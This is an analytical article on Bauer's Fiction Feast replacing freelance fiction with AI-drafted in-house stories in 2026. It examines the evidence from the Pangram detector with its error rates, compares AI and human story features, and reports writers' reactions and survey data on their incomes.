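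How much of a story is human work depends on what Bauer meant by "ideas" and "editing". An idea can be one line, such as two neighbours who make friends over a garden fence. If an editor typed in only that, the language model had to invent the characters, scenes, dialogue and ending. If an editor supplied a full synopsis, with the twist and clues worked out, most of the invention would be human. Editing can mean correcting commas or rewriting every paragraph. All of these would fit the statement, but they would produce very different stories. The assurance that AI has no "final say" on what gets published doesn't clarify much, because an editor who approves a draft unchanged still has the final say.

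The promise about journalism rules out AI in reporting, but the statement didn't address magazine material that is neither journalism nor fiction, such as puzzles and illustrations. Bauer also didn't promise to keep AI out of the fiction in its other titles. It said only that this trial was limited to *Fiction Feast*.

Bauer also left out most of what a contributor would need to judge the arrangement. It did not name the language model, describe the prompts, or say how long the pause would last or what result would count as a success for the trial. It also did not say whether its staff had used contributors' old stories as material, many of which it owns outright from the period when it bought all rights. Staff could have trained a model on the stories or pasted a few into a prompt as examples of the magazine's style. There is no evidence that they did either, and Bauer has not said that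 they didn't.

### Cuts elsewhere at Bauer

*Fiction Feast* is a very small part of a group that was reorganising its publishing business in several countries at the time. In a press release of 14 April, Bauer Media Group (2026) announced that it would close Bauer Xcel Media Deutschland, its German digital company, on 30 September. It planned to keep three core online brands, on food, television and astrology, and run them from its main publishing organisation. Eurofound, a European Union agency that records large restructurings, lists about 160 planned job losses.

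In Britain, Bauer proposed to bring its digital work closer to the rest of its publishing and warned, without giving figures, that some employees would be affected. According to Digiday's *Bauer Media Group slashes publishing headcount in company-wide restructure*, unnamed sources estimated that the cuts would reach 20% to 30% of the publishing division's staff, across several departments. Bauer declined to comment on the scale and confirmed only that the restructuring affected British jobs in digital publishing and that it had begun consulting affected staff.

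Bauer attributed part of the problem to AI. It said people increasingly got answers directly from platforms instead of visiting publishers' websites, and that advertising was also under pressure. The press release does not mention Google, but Brooker reported in *Bauer unveils major digital restructure hitting jobs in Germany and UK* that Bauer had cited Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, which can give readers what they want without a click through to the source.

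Other publishers were losing visitors as well. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* summarises a report by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and traffic from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell by 21%. The 280 media leaders in the institute's survey feared that search engines would send them 43% fewer readers within three years. These figures cover news sites worldwide, though, and Bauer did not publish its own.

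Lost clicks seem unlikely to have affected *Fiction Feast* directly, because the magazine sells printed copies, and Bauer described its print business as "resilient" in the same April release. Printing and delivery costs seem a more likely source of pressure. One anonymous source told Digiday that the war in Iran had disrupted shipping and made magazines more expensive to produce and distribute, and that this was another main reason for the cuts. Higher costs would matter to a cheap printed monthly, but the source was talking about Bauer as a whole.

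The management of Bauer's British magazines also changed during the pause. On 17 June Bauer Media Group (2026) announced that Helen Morris and Steve Prentice, joint chief executives of its UK publishing business, would leave at the end of the month. Amrit Baidwan, who had run digital publishing in Britain, had replaced them on 16 June. Rob Aherne, previously the division's "transformation director", became chief operating officer. Bauer credited Aherne with work on how AI affects the way audiences find and read content, not the way magazines produce it. It also credited Morris and Prentice with "a new operating process for editorial teams", but did not explain it.

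| Date in 2026 | *Fiction Feast* | Bauer's publishing business |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | | Announces the German closure and proposed UK restructuring |
| 25 April | Collins reports a large batch of rejections | |
| 2 June | Magazine tells Collins that it is pausing commissions | |
| 12 June | Email to regular writers, according to Brooker | |
| 16 June | | Baidwan and Aherne take over in the UK |
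| 30 June | | Morris and Prentice leave |
| 1 July | Bauer tells writers about its AI tools | |
| 10 July | Press Gazette publishes its report | |
| 13 July | Press Gazette adds Bauer's statement | |
| 30 September | | Planned closure of the German digital company |

The new management probably did not begin the pause, since the magazine had told Collins about it two weeks before Baidwan took over. It is less clear whether the new management introduced the use of AI, which Bauer disclosed two weeks after Baidwan took over but had probably begun earlier.

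No source shows that the restructuring, the fall in traffic from Google or the change of management caused Bauer to stop buying stories or start using AI. The closest link is that Bauer wanted an "economically sustainable setup" for its digital business in April and was reviewing *Fiction Feast* for "long-term sustainability" in June. Companies often use such phrases, so the similar wording is weak evidence of a common plan.

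Saving money is still a plausible motive, although the sums are small. At the magazine's 2025 rates, nine freelance stories would have cost £675 if each filled one page and £1,350 if each filled four. Replacing all 29 stories in every issue for a year would save at least £26,000 in fees, perhaps one junior employee's salary. That is negligible for a group with revenue of €2.2 billion, but it might matter to a single magazine's budget. The hours editors spent reading submissions may have been worth more to Bauer than the fees, but the company has not given a figure for either.

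## Checking the July stories: the detector result and a close reading

In Press Gazette's test, Pangram rated several of the nine team-credited stories as 100% AI-generated. This was the first public evidence that a language model had written the stories themselves. Brooker didn't say how many stories got this rating, which ones they were or which version of Pangram she used. The article's opening was less careful and applied the 100% rating to the in-house stories in general.

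The Pangram version was probably 3.3.2. *Pangram 3.3*, the company's technical summary (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), dates the release to 13 May and the last bug fix to 18 May. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) dates the release of Pangram 4 to 29 July, almost three weeks after the article.

### How the detector works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are, because language models tend to produce likely ones. GPTZero, a rival of Pangram, works partly in this way, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in its test of detectors. Pangram is instead a classifier, a neural network that its makers train on many examples of human and AI writing to sort new texts into those two groups.

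*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the original method. Emi and Spero assembled about 28 million human-written texts from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, including 300,000 pieces of creative writing. For each human text they used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and about the same length. Without this pairing, the detector might learn only that AI texts tend to be shorter or to cover certain subjects.

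Emi and Spero then ran the half-trained detector over the rest of their human texts and collected the false positives, the texts it wrongly labelled as AI. They generated mirrors of those texts, added both to the training set and trained the detector again, repeating this for as long as it helped. The false-positive rate on creative writing fell from 1.51% to 0.02%.

Because each AI mirror in the training set has the same subject as a human text, the detector has to rely mostly on how a text is written. If Bauer's staff supplied the ideas for the stories, as the company claims, that would probably not affect the score.

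Pangram 3 added a way to measure partial use of AI. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *EditLens*. They had language models edit human texts, with instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting everything, and calculated how much each edited version differed from the original. They then trained a model to estimate that difference using only the edited version. In Pangram 3.3, the score runs from 0 to 1. A text scoring up to 0.25 counts as human, between 0.25 and 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and above 0.75 as AI.

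Pangram divides a long text into segments, scores each one and then produces an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Even the shortest *Fiction Feast* stories, at about 700 words, are probably long enough for this.

### What "100%" means

Brooker doesn't explain what the percentage refers to, and there is more than one way to calculate it. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports Pangram 3.3 results for 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction. It scores each book by the percentage of its segments labelled anything other than human-written. By that measure, a story would score 100% even if the detector rated every segment as only lightly AI-assisted. If Press Gazette's figure counts only segments labelled as AI, each of those segments scored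 at least 0.75.

It may also matter whether Press Gazette paid for the service. When Pangram 3.0 came out, The Decoder reported that free users did not see the four categories. They saw lightly assisted text labelled as human and moderately assisted text labelled as AI-generated.

On either definition, 100% measures how much of the story the detector flagged, not how likely the detector is to be right. It also doesn't mean that a machine chose every word, because a segment can score above 0.75 and still contain a sentence that an editor wrote.

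### How often Pangram is wrong

Masrour and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or about one text in 10,000, for long pieces of creative writing in English. They also report that the detector missed 0.23% of AI-written creative texts. These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have found similarly few false positives.

The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an earlier version of Pangram on texts that included 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000. The excerpts averaged 967 words, close to the length of a one-page *Fiction Feast* story. Four language models wrote matching passages, and Pangram scored every AI passage higher than every human one. The test was probably easy, because the novels came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and Pangram's makers had used the same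 library in their own 2024 benchmark.

Two studies from October 2026 ran Pangram on other kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been almost absent. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. One error is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

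The detector misses AI text far more often than it mislabels human writing as AI. In the study of abstracts, it labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of the AI-rewritten texts as fully human, depending on the field. The problem is worse with new language models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as human, while classifying every human abstract correctly. Version 3.3.2 did much better. Pangram Labs says it adjusted the scores in version 3.1 to avoid false positives. A human result for one of the team's stories would therefore have been weak evidence that a person wrote it, while a positive result is much stronger evidence of AI text.

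These low rates apply to a clear AI verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram wrongly labelled very few of them "AI", but the errors were much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use. So it matters which definition of 100% Press Gazette used.

A second detector would have been a useful check, but Brooker mentions only Pangram. In the newspaper study, GPTZero agreed with an older version of Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram labeled human, but on only 392 of 500 that Pangram labeled AI. The comparison doesn't show which detector was wrong when they disagreed.

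### What one positive result shows, and what several show

A false-positive rate of 0.01% doesn't mean that a flagged story has a 99.99% chance of being AI-written. That chance also depends on how likely AI was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of AI texts flagged ÷ share of human texts flagged)

A cautious assumption, before testing, is that one story in ten from this kind of source is AI-written, because in the study of self-published books, one book in five was more than a quarter AI text. For Pangram's accuracy, we can assume the worst figures from the study of abstracts. It would then catch only 54.8% of AI texts, the lowest rate for any field, and wrongly flag 0.11% of human ones, the top of the confidence interval.

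If one story in ten is AI-written, 10,000 stories include 1,000 by AI and 9,000 by humans. At the cautious error rates, the detector flags 548 of the AI stories and about 10 of the human ones, so a flagged story has a 98.2% chance of being AI-written. With the company's own error rates for creative writing, the chance is 99.9%. If only one story in a hundred were AI-written, the chance at the cautious rates would be about 83%.

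Press Gazette had several positive results, which reinforce one another if the stories share an origin. Suppose that either a language model drafted all of the tested stories or people wrote all of them. If the detector's errors are also independent, each positive result multiplies the odds that a model drafted the stories by about 500, and three make it almost certain.

But the errors may well not be independent. Pangram's error rate varies with the kind of text. For version 3.3, Masrour and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.49% on poetry, about fifty times the rate for long creative writing, and they warn that false positives are also more likely on templated writing. If something about one editor's style or the magazine's formula caused a false positive in one story, it could do so again in the next. So could grammar software, if all the stories went through the same program.

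The last column of the table assumes that one false positive gives the next story a 50% chance of being a false positive too, and that a detector which has caught one AI story from a source will catch the others. Under these assumptions, each further positive result only doubles the odds that the stories are AI-written.

| Positive results | Odds of AI if errors are independent | Odds of AI if errors are shared |
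|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 to 1 (98.2%) | 55 to 1 (98.2%) |
| 2 | about 27,600 to 1 | about 111 to 1 (99.1%) |
| 3 | about 14 million to 1 | about 221 to 1 (99.6%) |

The 50% is invented, because none of these evaluations covers womag fiction. Press Gazette could have looked for shared errors by testing the 20 stories by named writers in the same issue, or team stories from before ChatGPT if there were any, but Brooker reports no such comparison. Pangram made a similar comparison in the Commonwealth prize dispute by running the detector on past winners.

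The uncertainty matters little in practice here. Bauer had already said on 1 July that it used AI for in-house stories, so a starting probability of one in ten was much too low. If the odds are even before the test, a single positive result gives a 99.8% probability of AI use, with the same cautious error rates.

### Comparing the test with Bauer's account

Bauer later said that AI had drafted "some – not all" of the stories. If Bauer meant the July issue, the test helps estimate how many. Suppose Press Gazette picked three stories at random and the detector was right about each. The chance that all three would be AI drafts is 67% if AI drafted eight of the nine stories, 24% if it drafted six, and about 5% if it drafted four. So AI probably drafted more than half of the nine. This inference is weaker if Press Gazette chose the stories that looked most suspicious, and stronger if it tested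 more than three.

Bauer also said that its editors had edited the drafts. It is harder to say whether a thoroughly edited draft would still score 100%. Thai and colleagues tried their model on Beemo, a collection of AI-written texts that expert editors had revised. The score fell for 88.9% of the documents, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drops varied widely, with a spread of 0.30, so some scores hardly changed while others fell most of the way. Heavier edits tended to lower the score more. *MixDetect* (2026), a newer method that scores each word separately, also gave AI text lower AI scores after people had edited it.

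A draft whose score started near 1 and fell by 0.33 would end at about 0.67, which Pangram 3.3 classifies as moderately AI-assisted. This is only a rough guide, because the company rescaled the scores for version 3.3 and the Beemo texts in this test were responses to general writing tasks and open questions, not magazine stories.

If fiction behaves in the same way, stories whose editors rewrote large parts of every draft would probably not have scored 100% several times in a row, at least if the figure counts only segments labelled as AI. Correcting punctuation, changing a name or replacing a few sentences could easily leave the score at 100%. The result fits light editing better than heavy editing, but it doesn't rule out heavy editing of a particular story. Pangram 4 might give a clearer answer, since *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it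 is better at texts that mix human and AI writing.

The score also can't show who wrote the first draft. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI lightly edit abstracts from scientific papers. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the edited versions. It flagged 80% of the edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, though some of those authors may already have used AI. The study counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag, so a flagged abstract didn't necessarily score 100%. Still, the results show that the detector can flag a person's own draft after light AI editing. Without Bauer's admission, the score would have left open the possibility that staff wrote the July stories and used AI only to tidy them up.

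A detector score also couldn't confirm that the ideas were human. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) sorts texts by who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. Pangram 4.1 had no false positives in that study and caught 96.7% of the fully AI texts, but the study doesn't score it on AI prose with human ideas, which is the arrangement Bauer described.

The result does offer a hint about whether Bauer's staff had trained a model on contributors' old stories, which Bauer left open. In the 2025 comparison of AI and expert writers described earlier, training a model further to imitate human style cut the detection rate for its creative writing from 97% to 3%, so a model trained this way on womag fiction might have escaped detection by Pangram. The 100% results suggest that Bauer's staff prompted an ordinary model, although detectors may have improved since that experiment. Pasting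 a few old stories into the prompt as examples might not have changed the result.

### Nicola Martin's reading of the issue

Nicola Martin, who writes short stories and non-fiction, read the team's stories in the issue and criticised them on her blog. Brooker quotes her as saying that the characters were "simply names on a page" and the twists "extremely predictable". Martin also found little atmosphere and no jokes. She said that some plots didn't make sense and that the stories tended to be confusing, with lapses in continuity. Louise Hare's newsletter *What's it worth?* sums up Martin's verdict as familiar storylines, predictable outcomes and two-dimensional characters.

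Martin knew from the byline which stories to suspect. She also opposed the move, which she called cost-cutting, and predicted it would fail. A reader in that position will notice faults she might forgive in a colleague's story. In the blind tests described earlier, even practised writers often mistook AI stories for human ones and vice versa. Neither Brooker nor Hare reports how Martin rated the 20 stories by named writers, some of which may also have had thin characters and obvious twists.

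Some of her complaints are more open to bias than others. Readers can disagree about atmosphere or whether a twist is predictable, but anyone with the magazine could check for a lapse in continuity, such as a character who leaves the room and then speaks in it. Neither account gives an actual example. If Martin is right about the lapses, they also count against Bauer's account, because catching them is a basic part of editing.

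Other expert readers have made some of the same criticisms of AI fiction. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), creative-writing experts explained how they told AI stories from human ones. Three mentioned poor character development, with characters who appeared and vanished without affecting anything, and three said AI struggled with endings. But they were describing models from 2023, and those of 2026 are far better.

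### How AI and human stories differ on average

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human stories on a much larger scale. It took 10,272 short stories by human authors from published anthologies and used a language model to work out a writing prompt for each. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the same prompts. This gave 61,608 stories in all, averaging 4,753 words.

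The researchers wanted to know whether AI stories differ in what happens and how the story unfolds, apart from the wording. They had one language model summarise a sample of 600 stories in a fixed format, compare the versions and propose questions that distinguished them. Removing duplicates left 304 questions, such as whether the narrator states the theme or how often the story jumps in time. Another model answered these for every story. Human checkers agreed closely with its answers on a sample of 240.

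A classifier that used only the 257 questions unrelated to style then sorted human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%. Macro-F1 accounts for both kinds of error and gives human and AI stories equal weight. The table shows some of the differences behind this score.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
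| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Story ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Feelings conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Imagery based on smell | 82% | 57% |
| Narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

Martin's complaint about predictable twists fits these results best. AI stories have more linear plots and tie up more loose ends. Human stories more often contain a revelation that makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes, which is close to what a *Fiction Feast* twist is supposed to do. The familiar storylines in Hare's summary also fit the results. When Russell and colleagues compared the six versions written from each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

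The evidence partly supports the complaint about characters. AI protagonists are less often morally ambivalent, which can make them seem flat, but AI stories also pay more attention to what characters think and feel. None of the differences Russell and colleagues highlight involves jokes.

The results for atmosphere were the opposite. AI stories described more smells and physical sensations than human ones, and more often used the setting to reflect a character's mood. Perhaps the team's stories were too short for much description, or editors cut it to fit the page. Martin may also have found such details mechanical, since mentioning the smell of rain doesn't necessarily give a story atmosphere.

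The lapses in continuity don't match AI fiction well either, because AI plots had tighter chains of cause and effect. But a tightly built plot can still contain a slip, such as a neighbour whose name changes halfway through. An editor who shortened a draft could also have cut a sentence that a later scene depended on. Lawrence blamed length for AI's failures, but these stories were 3,000 words or fewer.

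Even where Martin's observations agree with *StoryScope*, they are weak evidence of who wrote a particular story. A story without subplots is only about 1.4 times as likely to come from the AI group as from the human one. In the cautious example above, a single Pangram result changed the odds by a factor of about 500. The *StoryScope* classifier did well because it combined hundreds of weak clues, while Martin used a handful to judge the stories' quality.

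*Fiction Feast* is also a poor match for the anthologies. A womag story of 1,000 words usually has no room for a subplot, whoever writes it, and the parent weekly's guidelines called for a strong plot and a twist, so many human womag stories would probably look like AI on several rows of the table. Russell and colleagues chose long stories partly because short ones can't support such detailed analysis. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a later check on the method, notes that the method's questions about perspective don't fully capture who tells a story or through whose eyes the reader sees it.

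One *StoryScope* experiment is directly relevant to Bauer's editing. Russell and colleagues had Google's model Gemini revise 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten passages and other typical AI phrasing, guided by examples from professional writers. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, because the plots and characters had hardly changed. If Bauer's editors mainly polished sentences, the predictable twists and thin characters in an AI draft would have remained, because an editor would have had to rework the plot to remove them.

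## What contributors said and what they stood to lose

Only a few of the magazine's writers have commented publicly. Brooker quotes two regular contributors, Gabrielle Mullarkey and Patsy Collins, as well as Martin and a commenter named Sharon. Mullarkey spoke to Press Gazette, and the other remarks come from blogs. Another contributor, Geoff Bagwell, wrote an essay about losing work to AI. These few may not be typical, since 13 named writers appeared in the July issue alone and people with strong feelings are more likely to speak up.

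### Staffing pressures and the magazine's future

Mullarkey, who had work in the July issue, said she was "disappointed" but "not surprised", because she understood "the staffing pressures" on companies like Bauer. No other contributor was as sympathetic. Her explanation is plausible, since Bauer was cutting jobs that spring and an editor with fewer colleagues has less time to read submissions. But the British cuts Bauer confirmed were in digital publishing, and nobody has reported that *Fiction Feast* lost staff.

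Staffing pressures are also a better explanation for a magazine's decision to stop reading submissions than for a decision to use AI. A reprint takes less work than an AI draft, which somebody has to plan, prompt and edit.

In its email of 1 July, Bauer gave the magazine's long-term future as its justification. If *Fiction Feast* closed, its writers would lose a buyer for good and its readers would lose the magazine. If AI drafts keep it going, it might buy stories again one day, as Bauer suggested to Collins in June.

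This argument is hard to assess without sales figures or costs. Cutting fees saves little and doesn't reduce the cost of paper, printing, delivery or salaries. It could rescue a magazine only if the magazine were already close to breaking even or also saved a lot of editors' time.

The argument also has little value for the writers unless commissions resume, because they earn no more from a magazine that survives without buying their stories than from one that has closed.

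### Geoff Bagwell's email

Geoff Bagwell (2026) was much more pessimistic in *AI has taken my job*, an essay for the weekly magazine *The Spectator*. He had published more than 300 stories in women's magazines over 15 years, including ghost stories in *Woman's Weekly* and romances in *Fiction Feast*. He quotes an email, signed "Rebecca", that thanked him for his contributions and told him "our in-house team will be using AI tools to compile future editions".

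Bagwell doesn't name the magazine that sent the email. *Fiction Feast* is the obvious candidate, because he wrote for it and Bauer also mentioned an in-house team and AI tools in its 1 July email. But in that email, which Brooker printed, Bauer told writers that it used AI "exclusively for our in-house stories", while Bagwell's correspondent described using it to compile whole editions. Bagwell may have shortened the email for effect or received a separate reply, or another magazine may have written to him. He says the email arrived "this week", but his essay was online by 21 July, almost three weeks after Bauer's email, so this doesn't settle which magazine sent it. The email he describes is therefore weak evidence that Bauer planned to use AI more widely than it had said.

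He also wondered whether Rebecca existed, and imagined somebody arriving at an office, switching on a computer and going home while it made the magazine. The joke reflects a serious worry, but he offers no evidence for it, and Bauer says its editors supply the ideas and edit the drafts.

A few months earlier, Bagwell had asked ChatGPT for a humorous 700-word love story with an unexpected and emotionally satisfying ending. He thought the result was funny and as good as anything he had written or read, though he never submitted it to a magazine. Bagwell has sold 300 stories and knows what editors buy, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he knew that AI had written the story, he judged only one, and his essay doesn't include it.

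Martin came to the opposite conclusion about the team's stories in the July issue. Both could be right, since ChatGPT may have done well with Bagwell's prompt, while Bauer's staff may have used a different model, written worse prompts or introduced mistakes while editing.

Bagwell predicted the end of all human creativity, because nobody would spend years learning to do what a computer does in seconds. His own essay suggests otherwise, since he says he enjoyed inventing characters and working out twists. People who enjoy that can keep writing for little pay, as many womag writers already do.

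He argues more convincingly that when magazines stop paying for stories, unknown writers lose a place to get published and a reason to think they might make some money. At *Fiction Feast*, though, most newcomers had lost that chance almost ten years earlier, when the magazine closed its list.

### Collins's objection about consent

Collins said she was "really sad" about the change. She wrote that AI doesn't create fiction and that its output is "sourced from real writers work, used without their consent". She had already argued in Womagwriter's *AI how does it impact writers* (2024) that AI combines existing work and repackages it.

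"Repackages" is misleading about how language models work. During training, a model adjusts billions of internal numbers to get better at predicting the text it is shown. It uses those numbers to write a story, rather than looking up old stories and joining pieces of them, although it can sometimes reproduce a passage it has memorised. Collins is right that the model could not write fiction without the human writing it learned from. Whether the result counts as creating something depends partly on what the word means, and human writers also learn by reading.

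The complaint about consent doesn't depend on that question. The best evidence from British writers on consent is ALCS's *A Brave New World?*, a survey that drew 13,574 responses between June and August 2024. Asked if AI models had been trained on their work, 77% didn't know and 8% said yes. Of the 1,046 who said yes, 73, or 7%, said they or their publisher had given permission. Another 76% said nobody had, and the rest didn't know.

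These answers show what writers believed, and few of them could check. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a much higher proportion in a survey from early 2025, with 59% of novelists saying they knew that AI companies had used their work without permission or payment. The Cambridge researchers asked only published novelists, whose books circulate as e-books and in pirated collections, while ALCS also heard from academics, journalists and people who had stopped writing.

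Neither survey shows whether Bauer's tools were trained on womag stories. Stories that appeared only in a printed magazine are probably less likely than novels to be in the training data, though the data could include Collins's published collections.

Even if an AI company had asked every author's permission and paid them all, *Fiction Feast* could still have used the company's model to replace its contributors. Bagwell saw this too, and complained that artists' organisations argue mostly about compensation and overlook the new writers who will never be published. Some ALCS members also worried about being replaced, and one wrote, "I do not want to train AI to take my job".

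Writers disagree about whether payment would be enough. In the ALCS survey, 91% thought they should be asked for permission. But when ALCS asked about a licence that would let companies train AI on their work, 48% said they would support it, 17% said they wouldn't and 35% weren't sure. ALCS hoped to run such a scheme, so it had an interest in the answer.

Some writers also use AI to draft their own fiction. Of the 1,269 people in the survey who had knowingly used AI for work, 148 had used it to generate their output. One was a romance writer who published a novel a month to support a family and used AI to plan, edit and write sections of the books. Unlike the *Fiction Feast* contributors, that writer chose to use the tool and kept the income.

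### How many lost readers would cancel the saving

Sharon, the commenter Brooker quotes, accused Bauer of lacking respect for writers and readers and hoped the decision would "come back and bite them". Martin was "100% certain" that it would backfire, because poor stories would put readers off and they would stop buying the magazine.

A rough calculation shows how many readers that would take. If each of the nine stories would have cost £100, the price of a two-page story, Bauer saved £900 on the July issue. That is the full cover price of about 257 copies at £3.50:

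£900 ÷ £3.50 ≈ 257

But shops and wholesalers take a share of the cover price, so Bauer would have to lose more shop sales than this to cancel the saving. Subscribers pay about £2.50 an issue, so losing about 360 of them would cancel it. Those on the introductory offer pay only £1.67, so more of them would have to leave.

Staff time could raise or lower the result, depending on whether prompting and editing the drafts takes longer than reading submissions did. The table shows how much this might matter. The prices and the number of stories are real, but the fee, Bauer's half share of the cover price and the staff costs are assumptions.

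| What is assumed | Saving per issue | Bauer's income per lost copy | Lost copies that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine stories at £100, full cover price | £900 | £3.50 | 257 |
| The same, but all lost readers are subscribers | £900 | £2.50 | 360 |
| The same, but Bauer keeps half the cover price | £900 | £1.75 | 514 |
| Half the cover price, and AI drafts need 18 extra hours at £20 | £540 | £1.75 | 309 |
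| Half the cover price, and editors save 20 hours at £20 | £1,300 | £1.75 | 743 |
| Half the cover price, and AI replaces all 29 stories | £2,900 | £1.75 | 1,657 |

The table leaves out printing and delivery costs. Bauer saves some of that money when it sells fewer copies, so the true break-even numbers are probably higher. Any advertising income that depends on the number of readers would lower them.

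On most of these assumptions, Martin could be right even if only a small share of readers left. A loss of 514 readers would be about 2.6% of the total if the magazine sold 20,000 copies a month, or about 1% if it sold 50,000. Both circulation figures are invented for illustration.

Contributors might account for some of the loss, since writers and their families are customers too. If the 13 named writers in the July issue and ten friends or relatives of each stopped buying the magazine, it would sell 143 fewer copies. Ten is a guess and may be too high, but the closed list presumably has more than 13 people on it.

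It is less clear that ordinary readers will leave. On average, the general readers in Chakrabarty's experiment preferred the AI writing, and so did Lawrence's voters, according to PC Gamer. Neither group was paying for a magazine every month, so the results don't refute Martin, but they make "100% certain" look much too confident.

Sales figures from before and after July would be a better test. Since print magazines often lose readers anyway, a fall in sales at *Fiction Feast* would support Martin only if it was larger than the fall at similar magazines that still buy their fiction. A price rise or a change in where shops display the magazine could also distort the comparison.

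### What the fees were worth to writers

Hare, who has never written for the magazine, was more concerned about the writers' income. She said many of them rely on "small streams of regular income" to get by, and thought it crazy to give up good fiction to save such small fees.

The usual benchmark for writers' incomes is a 2022 survey for ALCS by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. People who spent at least half their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 a year from self-employed writing, down from an inflation-adjusted £17,608 in 2006. The share of this group who earned all their income from writing fell from 40% to 19% over the same period.

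One £100 story is worth 1.4% of a yearly writing income of £7,000. A writer who sold one every month would earn £1,200 a year, or about 17% of that income. Bagwell's 300 stories in 15 years average 20 a year, which would earn £2,000 at the same assumed fee, though he sold them to several magazines and may have been paid more for some. A commenter on Womagwriter in 2024 remembered somebody selling over 80 stories in a year, which would have earned over £8,000 at £100 each, but thought this was no longer possible because so many magazines had gone.

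So losing *Fiction Feast* would make little financial difference to a writer who sold it one or two stories a year, but could cost a regular contributor a noticeable part of their writing income. At £100 a story, a year of issues with 29 stories each comes to £34,800 in fees, about five times the median writing income in CREATe's main group of authors. Divided among everyone on the closed list, that is much less per person.

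Survey respondents had a median household income of £50,000, and CREATe concluded that many writers depend on a partner or someone else at home who earns well. But that doesn't help a writer without such support. Galton had taken a cleaning job after she stopped selling to *Woman's Weekly*, so the fees clearly mattered to her.

The pause also put at risk the fees for stories the magazine had accepted but not yet printed. Writers who tried to sell these stories elsewhere had fewer magazines to send them to and would compete with other *Fiction Feast* contributors doing the same.

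The £7,000 figure comes from a survey that CREATe sent to 60,000 authors. Creative PEC's *Authors' Earnings in the UK* reports that just over 2,700 took part, or between 4% and 5%, and they may have differed from those who didn't. The survey asked about the tax years 2019/20 and 2020/21, so the figure partly reflects the pandemic and doesn't show how generative AI has affected earnings. Researchers finished collecting the answers months before ChatGPT came out, so AI-written fiction can't have caused the long fall in earnings that they found.

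### Surveys of income lost to AI

Later surveys of writers covered AI directly, and the Cambridge survey is the most relevant to fiction. Clementine Collett, who led it, surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents and other publishing professionals between February and May 2025. Among the novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to in future. Two-thirds of all respondents considered romance writers extremely threatened, a higher share than for any other genre. Romance is probably the closest the survey comes to womag fiction, although *Fiction Feast* prints plenty of stories that aren't romances.

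Novelists can lose this income without publishers replacing their novels. According to the University of Cambridge, many depend on copywriting or translation, where AI is taking work, and some have found books on Amazon under their names that they didn't write. Others blamed competition from AI-written books. The loss is much more direct when a magazine stops buying a writer's stories and prints AI-drafted ones instead.

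In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its members about work lost to AI. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had already lost work, and that 65% of fiction writers expected their future income to suffer. According to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, 787 people replied, roughly one in sixteen of the society's 12,500 or so members at the time.

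The highest figures come from a report that the society published with four other creators' organisations in January 2026. In it, 86% of authors said AI had reduced their earnings, 72% said it had cut their job opportunities, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. The article doesn't say how many authors responded. It also reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had lost commissions. These shares are identical to those in the 2024 survey, so some of the evidence was probably two years old.

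The five organisations were also campaigning for new rules on AI. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release from one of them, says that the report draws on the organisations' own surveys and represents over 80,000 creators. That appears to be their combined membership rather than the number of survey respondents. It also cites a separate survey in which photographers' income was "down by 142%", which is possible only if their average income became negative. This is a reason to check the organisations' numbers before relying on them, although the figure is not about authors.

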